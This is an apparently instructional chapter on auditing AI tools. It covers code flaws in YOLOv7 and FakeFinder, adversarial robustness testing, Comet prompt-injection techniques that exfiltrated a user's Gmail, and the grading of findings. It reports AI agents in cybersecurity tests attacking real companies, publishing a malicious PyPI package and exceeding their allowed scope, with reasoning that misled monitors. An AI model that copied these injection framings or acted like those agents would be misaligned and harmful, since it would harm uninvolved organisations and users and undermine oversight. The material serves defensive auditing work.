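Static analysis programs search code for suspicious patterns without running it. Trail of Bits used two, Semgrep and CodeQL, on YOLOv7. Semgrep looks for patterns that testers have written as rules, and CodeQL turns the code into a database that testers can query. The firm's own Semgrep rules for machine-learning libraries flagged YOLOv7's unsafe file format for models. CodeQL's public rules found several code-quality problems.

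In their appendix on the scanning tools, Crighton and colleagues attribute only one of the 12 numbered findings to these tools, though the report's summary says that scanners uncovered multiple security issues. That one finding came from rules written for machine learning. Before relying on a clean scan, auditors should check whether the scanner's rules cover the libraries that the audited software uses.

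Scanners are better at finding a dangerous function than at judging whether an outsider can exploit it. Crighton and colleagues list 17 places where YOLOv7 passes text to the operating system as a command, and say that many, but not all, are vulnerable. Such a call is harmless if the text never changes, but dangerous if the text comes from a file that a stranger can edit. The code that reads the file may be in a different part of the program.

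### FakeFinder's unchecked file name

Ashley then read FakeFinder's code himself. The API saved each clip under the name that came with it, without checking that the file was a video or removing parts of the name that the operating system would read as a path to another folder. An outsider could therefore put a file of their choice almost anywhere in the API's file system and overwrite existing files.

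Three other features of the set-up made this much worse:

- The API ran in a debugging mode that reloads the program whenever its code changes. An outsider could replace the code, and the machine would run the new version.
- The API ran with full administrator rights inside its container, the sealed-off environment that holds it.
- The API had credentials for FakeFinder's cloud storage, which the attacker could take.

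Brennen and Ashley conclude that an attacker could view other users' clips, change FakeFinder's code while it was running, leak credentials, rent machines on the owner's account and tamper with the stored detectors. Tampering could do the most harm to an intelligence analyst, who might keep trusting a detector that an opponent had altered to label certain fakes as real.

The system offered no way to log in remotely, so adding a user account wouldn't have been enough for an attacker. Crudely replacing the API would have stopped FakeFinder from working, and someone would have noticed. But a careful attacker might have gone unnoticed, because much of the activity would take place inside a single cloud account, where standard monitoring of incoming and outgoing traffic may not detect it.

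A scanner might have listed the debugging mode and the administrator rights as separate, minor warnings, but Ashley could see how they combined with the file name. Manual reading is slow, and its results depend on who does it. Auditors with limited time should start where outside data enters the program, follow it to each place where it is used, and look for assumptions that the code doesn't enforce. In FakeFinder, for example, the API didn't check that a file name was only a name.

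### Model files and settings that run as code

YOLOv7 has several faults that are typical of machine-learning software. One is that it saves and loads model weights in Python's pickle format. Pickle files contain instructions for rebuilding objects, and Python carries out those instructions when it loads the file. Crighton and colleagues describe an attacker who adds instructions to steal the victim's credentials. The model still loads correctly, so the victim sees nothing wrong. YOLOv7 can also download missing weights from an outside site, so anyone who took over that site could attack YOLOv7's users.

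Another fault is in how YOLOv7 handles configuration files, which describe the layers of a model. It evaluates some of the text in these files as Python code, so an attacker can replace an ordinary entry with a command that runs when someone starts training. Many people would use a configuration file from a stranger even though they would never run a program from one.

A pretrained model can trigger the same fault, because the model file can carry its own copy of the configuration. The command is harder to spot there because the file isn't readable text. Files that describe a dataset are also risky, since YOLOv7 may run a download command from the description if it can't find the data. Auditors who find one such fault should therefore look for every other way the same kind of text could reach the program.

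Crighton and colleagues rate all of these attacks as difficult because the attacker first has to get a malicious file to the victim. But people share model files constantly. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) reports more than 200,000 public models on Hugging Face for PyTorch, the library that YOLOv7 uses.

Hugging Face checks uploaded models with PickleScan, a program that compares the instructions in a file with a list of dangerous ones. JFrog, a software security company, found three flaws in PickleScan that let malicious files avoid proper detection. Two of the flaws caused PickleScan to fail to read files that PyTorch would still load. The maintainers fixed all three in September 2025, about two months after JFrog reported them. JFrog sells competing protection, but the fixes suggest the flaws were real.

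Auditors should treat a scan that ends in an error as a failed check. Developers can reduce the risk further by switching to a format such as safetensors, which stores models without allowing them to run code. To protect themselves, auditors also need to open unfamiliar models only on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or client data.

### Malformed inputs

Fuzzing is easy with text, since a tester can send a program longer and longer strings until something breaks. It is harder with video because the software that unpacks the video will often reject a file with randomly changed bytes before it reaches the detector. FakeFinder's auditors left fuzzing out because they had no time to build their own generator of varied frames.

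A small set of awkward files is a reasonable substitute. For the newsroom's detector, the set could include a clip with a single frame, a clip one pixel wide, a text file renamed as a video and a clip with a very long name. The auditors should test these files on a copy of the tool, because one may crash it.

YOLOv7 has faults that such tests could expose. Crighton and colleagues examined the code and found that certain images can cause a division by zero and stop the program. In a self-driving car, this could disable object detection while the car is moving. An ordinary user could also accidentally crash YOLOv7 by choosing an unsuitable image size, because the program corrects the size but passes the original value to the converted model.

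A fuzzer that looks only for crashes would probably have missed FakeFinder's worst flaw, because the API saved the file in the wrong place without crashing. To catch such a flaw, testers must first decide what should never happen, such as a new file appearing outside the temporary folder, then check for it after each input. Wrong predictions don't cause crashes either, so fuzzing a model's answers also requires a rule, such as those used in metamorphic tests.

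### Comparing a model before and after conversion

Developers often convert a trained model into another format before releasing it, for instance so it can run without Python. YOLOv7 does this by tracing, in which PyTorch runs the model on an example input, records the calculations, and uses the recording as the new model.

Tracing can go wrong when a model does different things with different inputs. Suppose a model applies an extra correction to images with more than ten objects. If the example image used for tracing contains only two, the recording leaves out the correction, and the converted model never applies it. Crighton and colleagues found code of this general kind in YOLOv7's models and concluded that the deployed model gives different results from the original. They don't report how often the results differ or by how much.

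An attacker could exploit differences between a model and its converted copy by training the model to behave well in its original form but misbehave on certain images after conversion. Tests of the original would not reveal the problem. Even without an attacker, an audit can miss errors if the auditors measure error rates on the original weights while customers use a converted copy.

The check itself is simple:

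1. Choose inputs that differ in ways likely to matter, such as image size and number of objects, and add a sample of ordinary ones.
2. Run both versions on the same inputs, with identical preparation.
3. Compare the raw scores. Tiny differences from rounding are normal, so set a tolerance in advance.
4. Compare the decisions, and investigate each one that changed.

PyTorch includes a checker that can repeat the comparison on randomly generated inputs. Random noise may never contain enough objects to reach the missing correction, so auditors need real images too. Even a thorough comparison would probably miss a backdoor that responds only to a few images the attacker has chosen. To find one, auditors have to examine the model's code for behaviour that depends on the input.

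### Testing robustness to altered inputs

A model can be free of all these faults and still be easy to fool. Auditors measure its robustness by altering inputs in ways that shouldn't change the right answer. Suppose an attacker may replace an input x with any x′ that differs from it by at most ε. The model's robust accuracy is the share of inputs that it gets right whatever permitted change the attacker makes:

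robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σ min [f(x′) = y], with the minimum over all x′ where d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Here f(x′) is the model's answer, y is the correct one, and d measures the size of the change. The bracket equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For images, d is often the largest change to any pixel. If ε is 8, each pixel's brightness can change by up to 8 levels on a scale of 0 to 255.

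Auditors can't try every permitted change to an input, so they run an attack that searches for a harmful one. If the attack finds one, the model is not robust on that input. If it doesn't, a better attack still might, so the accuracy measured under attack is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) explains how to keep this limit from being misleadingly high. It recommends that testers first state the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. In the newsroom's case, the attacker might want a fake to score below 0.7, have an ordinary account with 50 uploads a day, and be able to crop, blur and recompress the clip. A cap on pixel changes would suit this case poorly, because cropping can alter almost every pixel while viewers hardly notice.

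The attack also has to account for any defence. Suppose the detector slightly blurs each clip before scoring it, to remove small manipulations. An attack designed for the model alone may fail because the blur destroys its changes. A real attacker who knew about the blur would include it in the calculation to find changes that survive it. If the defence adds random noise, the attack should use a change that works on average over many random draws of that noise.

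Finally, testers have to check that a failed attack wasn't just a weak one. These checks are based on the 2019 paper:

| Check | Sign of a weak attack |
|---|---|
| Allow larger changes. | Success doesn't rise towards 100%. |
| Let the search run longer. | Success is still rising when the search stops. |
| Compare white-box and black-box attacks. | The black-box attack does better, despite knowing less. |
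| Try random changes of the same size. | They work as well as the attack. |
| Run the attack on a model without the defence. | It fails there too. |

The third sign often appears when a defence makes the gradients useless without making the model safer. A white-box attack that follows the gradients then searches in the wrong direction, while an attack that only tries inputs and compares scores can still succeed.

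Auditors should also combine the results of different attacks for each input. If three attacks each fool the detector on 30 of 100 fakes, their average success rate is 30%. But the attacks may succeed on different fakes, so an attacker who tried all three could fool the detector on as many as 90.

Nasr, Carlini and co-authors extended these ideas to language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and against attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates close to zero.

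### Four ways to get at a Comet user's email

In the Comet audit, Trail of Bits found four prompt injection techniques that worked on the browser's assistant. The attacker's web page presented its instructions as one of the following:

- directions for summarising the page;
- a security check that the assistant had to pass;
- a message from the system that runs the assistant;
- a request from the user.

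The testers used these techniques to build several attacks, some combining two techniques. Every attack began with an ordinary request for a summary and ended with the user's Gmail messages on an outside server. One attack used two pages, and the false permission on the first made the assistant more likely to follow the instructions on the second.

One of the attacks worked only because its text contained accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the assistant recognised the message as fraudulent and ignored it. A tester who had tried only the corrected version could easily have concluded that the assistant was safe against that kind of message. Auditors should therefore try many wordings of an attack before reporting that it failed.

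Trail of Bits doesn't report how often each attack worked, so the results show that the attacks were possible in April 2025, before launch, but not how likely a user was to lose emails. Perplexity's security lead said the audit helped the company close the gaps before release. Trail of Bits recommends that developers keep a library of such attacks and run them regularly, which would show whether a later version had reopened a gap.

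Auditors can measure how often an attack succeeds without exposing anyone's mail. They set up a test mailbox, put a unique phrase in one message, and count how often the phrase reaches a server they control. They should run the test with the settings customers get, and separately with the safeguards off if they want to know what the model could do without them. The difference can be large. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during one test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software.

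### When tests reach real organisations

An AI agent can act, whereas a deepfake detector can only return a score, so a badly contained test of an agent can harm people who have nothing to do with the audit. This happened several times in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which its Claude models had to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a secret. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environment. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it on.

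- The fictional target in one exercise had the same name as a real internet domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning acknowledged that the company was real, but it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, which leaked credentials that the model used to get further in.
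- An internal research model couldn't reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed the attacks. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. The review missed some runs, and in a later assessment Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

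The later assessment also withdrew part of the first explanation. Anthropic had said, based on the models' written reasoning, that they attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer evidence that the internet was real, it still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the reasoning as biased and the behaviour as reckless. Auditors who record an agent's stated reasons should likewise test them before accepting them as an explanation.

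Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it normally checks whether a fictional name is already in use, but in this case it missed the real domain, which was not widely known. The attacks occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. They were hard to spot in the logs because the exercises themselves involved hacking. Irregular also says that the model's instructions gave the internal addresses of the simulated target, while Anthropic says that none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. Both accounts can be true, because a prompt can give a target's addresses without saying that other systems are off limits.

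OpenAI and Meta also reported that their models had reached the internet during Irregular's tests, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Security experts told the outlet that Irregular's account left key questions unanswered. The account doesn't give the total number of incidents.

### Containing a tool that can act

These cases suggest several precautions for any audit of an agent, including a small one:

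1. Block internet access on the network itself. An instruction that says there is no access doesn't remove it. Before each run, try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment.
2. Check the supporting services too. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an internal service for installing software packages, which had its own connection. They exploited unknown flaws in it, so a correct configuration wouldn't have been enough.
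3. Use invented names that can't lead to real organisations. Web addresses that end in ".test" are safe because nobody can register them. Check company names again before each run, since someone may have started using one.
4. Give the agent only accounts, data and credentials made for the test.
5. State which systems the agent may touch and what it may do on the internet, if it has access.
6. Allow the agent to report that a task is impossible. Before OpenAI's incident, none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These made up 22% of the tasks, but 93% of those that the agents discussed on their improvised message board.
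7. Watch the test while it runs, and name someone who can stop it.

The UK's AI Security Institute had followed part of the fifth rule. OpenAI (2026) describes a test in which the institute gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. The institute counted 19 events in which agents went beyond the intended limits. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which registered accounts with outside services and made a server containing attack files reachable from the internet. The server set-up didn't work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that anyone's system contacted it.

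The institute noticed unusual data transfers on the fourth day and contained the activity within about an hour. Monitoring traffic is useful because it doesn't depend on the agent's own account of events. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

Warnings also have to reach someone who can act on them. An internal team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand the significance of that activity. The agents broke into Hugging Face the following week. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

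Strict containment can make tests less realistic. Irregular argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet. A model may also behave differently in a test that looks artificial. When Anthropic recreated the PyPI incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the figures to the real world.

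Auditors of a browser assistant can avoid much of this conflict by copying real web pages to their own server, adding the hostile text, and allowing the browser to reach only that server, the assistant's service and a test mailbox. The pages look real to the assistant, and if an attack succeeds, the stolen messages reach only the auditors' machine.

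## Deciding what counts as a finding

Testing leaves auditors with many observations, such as a crash, a stolen email, or a score that changes when they mirror a video clip, but only some of these are findings. A finding is a documented failure to meet a stated expectation, along with the evidence for it, the conditions in which it occurs and its consequence. Readers may overlook serious problems if auditors report every oddity, but reporting only what looks dramatic may leave out a dull fault that affects many people.

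### Five questions for each observation

1. Which expectation did the tool break? It could be a claim by the developer, the intended use in the scope, a law, or a security norm, such as never running code from a stranger's file. If the auditors can't name one, they may have a useful suggestion, but not a finding.
2. What evidence shows it? For a fault in the code, this means the relevant lines and, if possible, an input that triggers the fault. For an error rate, it means the counts and the uncertainty.
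3. Can someone else reproduce it? A colleague who took no part in the test should be able to follow the written steps and get the same result. If the tool's answers vary, the colleague should get a similar failure rate.
4. Who is harmed, and how? The answer may be people who never use the tool.
5. Under what conditions does it happen? These include the version, the settings, the kind of input and any access that an attacker needs.

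The newsroom's detector flagged 31 of 400 genuine clips, which is over the 5% limit in the scope, and the whole confidence interval lies above that limit. A second auditor can rerun the clips on release 4.2 at a threshold of 0.7. These false flags take up editors' time and delay true stories. The result applies to short clips that have been through a messaging app. The vendor never promised a rate of 5%, so the report should make clear that the detector fell short of the newsroom's needs rather than a vendor claim.

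FakeFinder's 644% figure may rest on a single false alarm among 32 clips. It gave the auditors a good reason to test more East Asian faces, but on its own it supports only the finding that nobody had tested the detector on enough people to rule out a large gap.

The third question often can't be answered because reports lack detail. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting problems with AI. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through a website, an API or another company's product. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

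Reports can also contain too much detail. The CVE Program, which runs the public list of known software vulnerabilities, held a forum in July 2026 on using AI to find vulnerabilities. Participants complained of duplicates, false positives and AI-generated reports so long that real faults were hard to assess, according to notes by the CVE Program (2026). One panellist asked for only the information needed to understand and reproduce a problem. Auditors who use AI to search code should reproduce each result themselves before they call it a finding.

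### Four kinds of finding

| Kind | Example | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Security fault | FakeFinder's API let an outsider overwrite its files. | Change the code. |
| Behavioural flaw | A hip-fracture model made a cluster of errors on abnormal bones. | Retrain the model, restrict its use, or have a doctor check such cases. |
| Gap between documentation and behaviour | FakeFinder's documentation didn't tell users that its detectors had learned mainly from face swaps. | Correct the documentation, or extend the tool. |
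| Weakness in the development process | YOLOv7 has no unit tests, which are short programs that each check one piece of code. | Write tests and run them after every change. |

Sorting findings this way helps because different people have to fix them. A programmer can fix the API in an afternoon, but retraining a model takes new data and may cause new errors.

One observation can lead to two findings. Brennen and Ashley reached FakeFinder's detectors and their weights through a debugging console that the developers had left on. The open console is a security fault. The recommended remedy, making sure that developers never commit code with debugging enabled, also addresses a weakness in the development process, because closing the console once would not stop developers from leaving it open in the next release.

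### Grading the YOLOv7 findings

Trail of Bits gives each finding two grades. Severity is how much harm the fault could do, and difficulty is how hard it is for an attacker to bring that harm about. Crighton and colleagues define the levels roughly as follows:

| Level | Severity | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | No immediate risk, but relevant to good security practice | Not used |
| Low | A small risk, or one that the client hasn't called important | The flaw is well known, and attackers can use or write simple tools for it |
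| Medium | User information is at risk, or an attack could cause reputational, legal or moderate financial harm | An attacker must write an exploit or know the system in depth |
| High | Many users could be affected, with serious reputational, legal or financial consequences | An attacker needs privileged access, another weakness or perhaps complex technical knowledge |

Either grade can also be "undetermined", which is better than a guess.

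The YOLOv7 review has 12 findings: five of high severity, two medium, four low and one informational. The unsafe loading of model files is rated high for severity, because a malicious file can run any code, and high for difficulty, because the attacker first has to get the file to the victim. Crighton and colleagues add that someone who can do this could probably attack in other ways too, though not always.

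Grading severity and difficulty separately lets readers judge a finding by their own circumstances. A student who trains YOLOv7 on files from her own laboratory can worry less about the unsafe format than a company that accepts models from customers. Difficulty can also drop suddenly if someone publishes a tool for the attack, while severity stays the same. But summaries tend to leave out difficulty. Trail of Bits' web page *YOLOv7* (2023) lists all 12 findings with only their severity, so readers see five marked "High" but don't learn that all five are hard to exploit.

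The difficulty grades do little to rank these findings, because 11 of the 12 are high. Those 11 include the missing test suite, which no attacker can exploit directly, and the fault that lets a malformed image stop the program. The report's summary calls the latter a low-effort attack for someone who controls the input. This is compatible with the high grade if the grade reflects the work of gaining that control. But on a server that accepts images from anyone, the attacker already has control, so the grade overstates the difficulty.

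Severity also depends on the conditions under which a flaw can be exploited. YOLOv7 decides whether a web address belongs to YouTube by looking for the site's name anywhere in the address, so an attacker can add the name to a link that leads elsewhere. Crighton and colleagues rate this flaw as low severity because it affects YOLOv7 only during object detection. The same mistake during training would be more severe, since an attacker could use it to corrupt the training data.

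The number of findings is a poor measure of a tool's quality, because it depends on how auditors group the problems they find. Crighton and colleagues group 24 places where YOLOv7 runs operating-system commands into two findings. They also count one unsafe function, which treats text from a configuration as code, as two findings, because an attacker can reach it through a configuration file or through a pretrained model. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) sensibly count two problems separately if developers can fix them independently. Removing the unsafe function would close both routes, so by that test YOLOv7 has at most four high-severity findings.

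### Maturity ratings

Some weaknesses aren't single faults. Crighton and colleagues therefore also rate 11 areas of YOLOv7's code for maturity:

- Missing: testing.
- Weak: arithmetic, data handling and maintenance.
- Moderate: access controls, complexity, configuration, cryptography and error handling.
- Satisfactory: logging and documentation.

These ratings help explain why faults occur. A developer who fixes all 12 findings but still has no tests will probably introduce similar faults later. The lack of tests is rated only informational, the lowest grade, but it is one of the reasons Crighton and colleagues give for calling the code unsuitable for critical applications. They expect the code to contain other faults and old ones to return. A reader who looked only at findings rated medium or higher would miss this problem.

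The ratings in the YOLOv7 audit are less precise than they look. In four of the five areas rated "moderate", the accompanying text calls the area "largely unconsidered", partly because some of these concerns hardly apply to YOLOv7. Configuration is also rated "moderate", even though a malicious configuration file can run an attacker's code. Auditors who use such ratings should add a "not applicable" option and say what a developer would have to do to reach the next level.

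### Grading a gap in false alarms

Trail of Bits designed its scales for security faults. Suppose the newsroom had added the question on skin tone, and a large enough test showed that the detector flags 12% of genuine clips of dark-skinned people and 5% of genuine clips of light-skinned people. This gap would be awkward to grade on those scales.

The severity scale covers effects on users and reputational, legal and financial consequences. The people in the clips aren't users, so a gap that delays their stories would count mainly if it embarrassed the newsroom or led to a lawsuit. The auditors could rate the gap "medium" on those grounds, but the rating should be based on the harm to the people in the clips.

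The difficulty scale doesn't fit at all, because nobody is attacking. The errors take no effort to cause, but a reader would take "Low" to mean that attackers have an easy job. "Undetermined" suggests that the auditors ran out of time.

The harm also depends on how many clips the detector screens and what happens to those it flags. If 60 of the newsroom's 200 genuine clips a week show dark-skinned people, the gap causes about four extra second checks a week. A platform that screened a million genuine clips with the same mix, and deleted every clip it flagged, would wrongly delete about 21,000 more because of the gap. The same flaw therefore deserves very different grades in the two places.

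Finally, the newsroom can change the size of the gap by moving the threshold, but it will then miss more fakes, a trade-off that a file-name check doesn't have.

Auditors can rewrite the severity levels to cover everyone the tool affects, and replace difficulty with frequency for harm that needs no attacker. The newsroom's finding could then read "severity medium, about four extra false alarms a week". Auditors should rank accidents and attacks in separate lists, because there is no good way to compare "four times a week" with "needs privileged access".

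### The OLMo exercise

In 2023, an AI incident database recorded two cases in which lawyers filed court papers containing precedents that a language model had invented. No attacker was involved. People who know that language models make things up could see these fake precedents as part of a known error rate or as a sign of a deeper fault.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a public attempt to decide what counts as a finding. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Over two days they filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

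The standard was OLMo's model card, a document that describes a model's purpose and performance. The organisers wrote a new card for the event and deliberately included claims that the model couldn't meet. They claimed that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model, and that a second model, WildGuard, would block harmful requests and answers. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of OLMo's quality compared with other models.

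A panel from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes judged each report on significance (whether the problem matters), evidence (whether the data supports the claim) and consistency (whether the behaviour contradicts the model card). Evidence caused the most trouble because many participants submitted a single prompt that produced a harmful answer, as they would have reported a vulnerability in ordinary software. But if a filter is documented as stopping 95% of harmful prompts, one that gets through doesn't contradict the model card. The participant has to show that a whole class of prompts gets through far more often than 5% of the time.

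The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they showed only one example of a known kind of failure. To keep people interested, it then introduced two prizes, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. McGregor and colleagues give no minimum number of examples for the larger prize. Participants soon mass-produced jailbreaks, prompts that conceal a harmful purpose to get past a model's safeguards, and the panel stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day. One security engineer, annoyed first by the high standard and then by the change, later proved systematic failures and earned $2,350 in total.

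The software recorded every prompt and answer, so nobody could hide the successful runs and submit only the failures. When the panel checked several reports against the records, the data didn't support the argument. Auditors should keep similar logs of their own tests, since they can also be tempted to pick the most striking examples.

Several other things went wrong:

- The panel learned during the event that WildGuard was running in a more permissive set-up than it had expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system asked OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, and OLMo could still answer. Many reports therefore reflected this set-up, which the participants couldn't see.
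- Each report needed something like a small peer review. The panel had to filter them in stages to cope with 200.
- The organisers had planned the event in three months and joined four separate software components together. Participants had no way to label each answer as harmful or harmless, so they had to explain their judgements in free text.
- Panellists often had to make judgement calls about what was harmful. The same answer could be fine for one user and dangerous for another, or illegal in one country and normal elsewhere.
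- Some reports needed experts in law or other fields. The panel had enough of them to hand, partly because most participants had similar backgrounds and sent in similar reports.

An auditor can avoid much of this by deciding, before testing begins, how many examples it takes to call a flaw systematic, who will label the answers, and exactly which configuration to test.

Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The model card's broad claim seemed to cover this use, although other documentation that the participants hadn't received ruled it out. The developers changed the card to exclude legal advice. McGregor and colleagues expect this to make harm much less likely among responsible users. That may be too hopeful, because OLMo would still answer legal questions and few people read model cards. When a developer resolves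 a finding by withdrawing a claim, auditors should record that the developer changed the documentation but not the model's behaviour.

A list of approved uses would leave less room for this. According to McGregor and colleagues, developers usually claim general usefulness and exclude each use that turns out badly. Developers could instead name the uses for which they have evidence and exclude the rest. McGregor and colleagues think a mixture of the two approaches is probably best.

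Developers' representatives also decided which reports against their own model qualified for payment. In an audit, the auditors should make that decision and let the developer respond.

### Is bad behaviour a vulnerability?

Whether a finding counts as a "vulnerability" affects who responds to it. Security teams watch the CVE list for faults in software they use, and companies pay outsiders for reports that fit their bounty rules. A finding outside those rules may not reach anyone who is obliged to act on it.

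Much of the disagreement over what counts as a finding is about definitions. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or as conditions that allow a violation of a security policy. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, which covers vulnerabilities as well as harm that involves no attacker.

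The current CVE rules took effect on 25 August 2026. They forbid the organisations that assign CVE numbers to decide solely on the type of technology, so a fault can't be left out just because it involves AI. They advise against listing behaviour with no security impact, and also against listing ways round a detection method that is inherently imperfect, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific fault. On a plain reading, the audits' results would fare like this:

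| Observation | A vulnerability under the CVE rules? |
|---|---|
| An outsider can overwrite FakeFinder's files. | Yes, because the attacker gains access. |
| YOLOv7 loads model files that can run code. | Probably, and in YOLOv7's own code, because PyTorch offers a safer way to load them. |
| A web page makes Comet send a user's emails to a stranger. | Probably, if the fault had reached the public version. |
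| Someone blurs a fake until a detector passes it. | Usually not, because detection is inherently imperfect. |
| A model misses fractures in patients with a bone disease. | No, because there is no security impact. |

Specialists have found it hard to decide which AI flaws count as vulnerabilities. When the CVE Program's working group on AI asked its members which cases deserved a CVE number, the answers were "surprisingly mixed" (CVE Program, 2025). By October 2025 the group had drafted guidance on prompt injection and unsafe model loading, and it reported that most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025). Prompt injection in a product can already get a number. For example, a record reproduced by GCVE covers a Salesforce programming tool in which text passed to a language model could lead to code injection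 in versions before 1.11.6.

Vendors tend to define findings more narrowly. OpenAI's CVE policy (2025) excludes jailbreaks, invented answers and ways round the company's content policies, and directs them to other channels. OpenAI also generally assigns no CVE number to faults on its own servers, since users have nothing to install. Longpre and colleagues found that Google's bounty programme recognises four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three, and sends content violations elsewhere. Four of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed, including programmes at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, accept only vulnerabilities.

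NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for the narrow view. It proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that a CVE number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is nearly always no. Any model can be fooled by some input, so a separate entry for each such input would only repeat what everyone knows. The company compares a model to a database that answers a malicious query. The database works as designed, and the fault is in the application that passed the query on. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for weights that someone has deliberately trained to contain a backdoor.

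This argument works well for deciding what belongs on the CVE list, but less well for deciding what counts as a fault. A list of numbered faults is most useful when each entry has a product, a version and a repair. But every output follows from a model's weights, so if "as designed" means that the calculation ran correctly, almost no answer could be wrong. Hospitals buy a fracture detector to find fractures. Its trouble with Paget's disease is specific to that model, and a public record would help other hospitals. It would therefore pass NVIDIA's second question and fail only because no security property is at stake.

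The wider category can also bring in more reports than reviewers can handle. At DEF CON, a loose definition led to a rush of $50 jailbreaks that quickly swamped reviewers, and maintainers of open-source software already struggle with the volume of security reports. Longpre and colleagues try to manage this by accepting every kind of flaw on one form and sorting reports by type at the start, so that each can go to the right recipients.

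It makes sense for auditors to use the five questions to decide whether something is a finding, and only then decide whether it is also a vulnerability. The second decision affects where they send it. In borderline cases, the CVE rules favour assigning a number so that people can at least discuss the "vulnerability-like" issue. If a supplier disagrees with an entry, the record can carry a "disputed" tag and an explanation. Some participants at the CVE Board meeting suggested that a group with several perspectives should settle such disputes, while others preferred to show both sides and let users judge. An audit report can easily show both sides by printing the developer's objection beside the finding.

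### Severity scores for AI agents

Security teams commonly grade vulnerabilities with CVSS, a scoring system that runs from 0 to 10. CVSS doesn't account for how much an AI agent can do once an attacker controls it. OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, is developing a supplement called AIVSS. The project released version 0.8 in March 2026 (Huang, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, 2026).

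AIVSS starts from a CVSS score, adds a score based on ten factors that can make a fault in an agent more dangerous, then adjusts for the threat and for existing protections. A prompt injection should therefore score lower in an assistant that can only summarise text than in one that can read email and send data out. This makes AIVSS an improvement on CVSS alone for tools like Comet.

However, the score doesn't solve the problem of behavioural flaws. Spektion, a security company, says it starts from the score of a published CVE, and a performance gap between skin tones or a missed fracture has no such score. As with risk priority numbers, the ratings are only positions on a scale, as OWASP's document acknowledges, so a total of 8.4 is hardly more informative than "high". Auditors who use the score should publish the ratings behind it.

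### When a test finds nothing

"No finding" can mean that nobody looked, that the test was too weak to reveal a fault, or that a good test revealed none. Readers can't tell which unless the report includes the tests that found nothing. For example, the YOLOv7 report needed one more sentence stating whether the auditors had checked that the outside packages were up to date. Without it, readers can't tell whether the packages passed a check or were never checked.

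The newsroom's auditors could write up such results like this:

| Situation | Wording |
|---|---|
| No test | "We did not test live streams." |
| A weak test | "The detector flagged none of ten genuine clips of people with scarred faces. Its true false positive rate on such clips could still be as high as 26%." |
| A strong test | "The detector missed 36 of 400 fakes, or 9%, so its miss rate on fakes like these is very probably below the 15% limit." |
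| A search | "A security engineer spent two days trying to open editors' clips from another account and found no way to do it." |

The third entry is better described as evidence that the tool met an expectation, and developers deserve to have that recorded. The fourth is weaker, because another engineer might succeed. Crighton and colleagues warn generally that their findings aren't a complete list of YOLOv7's faults. They also name the parts they examined less closely, which is more useful, because a general warning would apply equally to a careful audit and a careless one.

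Leaving out tests that found nothing also distorts the findings. A reader who heard about Saisiyat but not the languages IQT Labs had tried before it might conclude that RoBERTa is generally bad with foreign names. Brennen and Ashley avoided this by reporting FakeFinder's more reassuring results alongside the 644% figure. Their samples were small, but readers learned which tests had found little.

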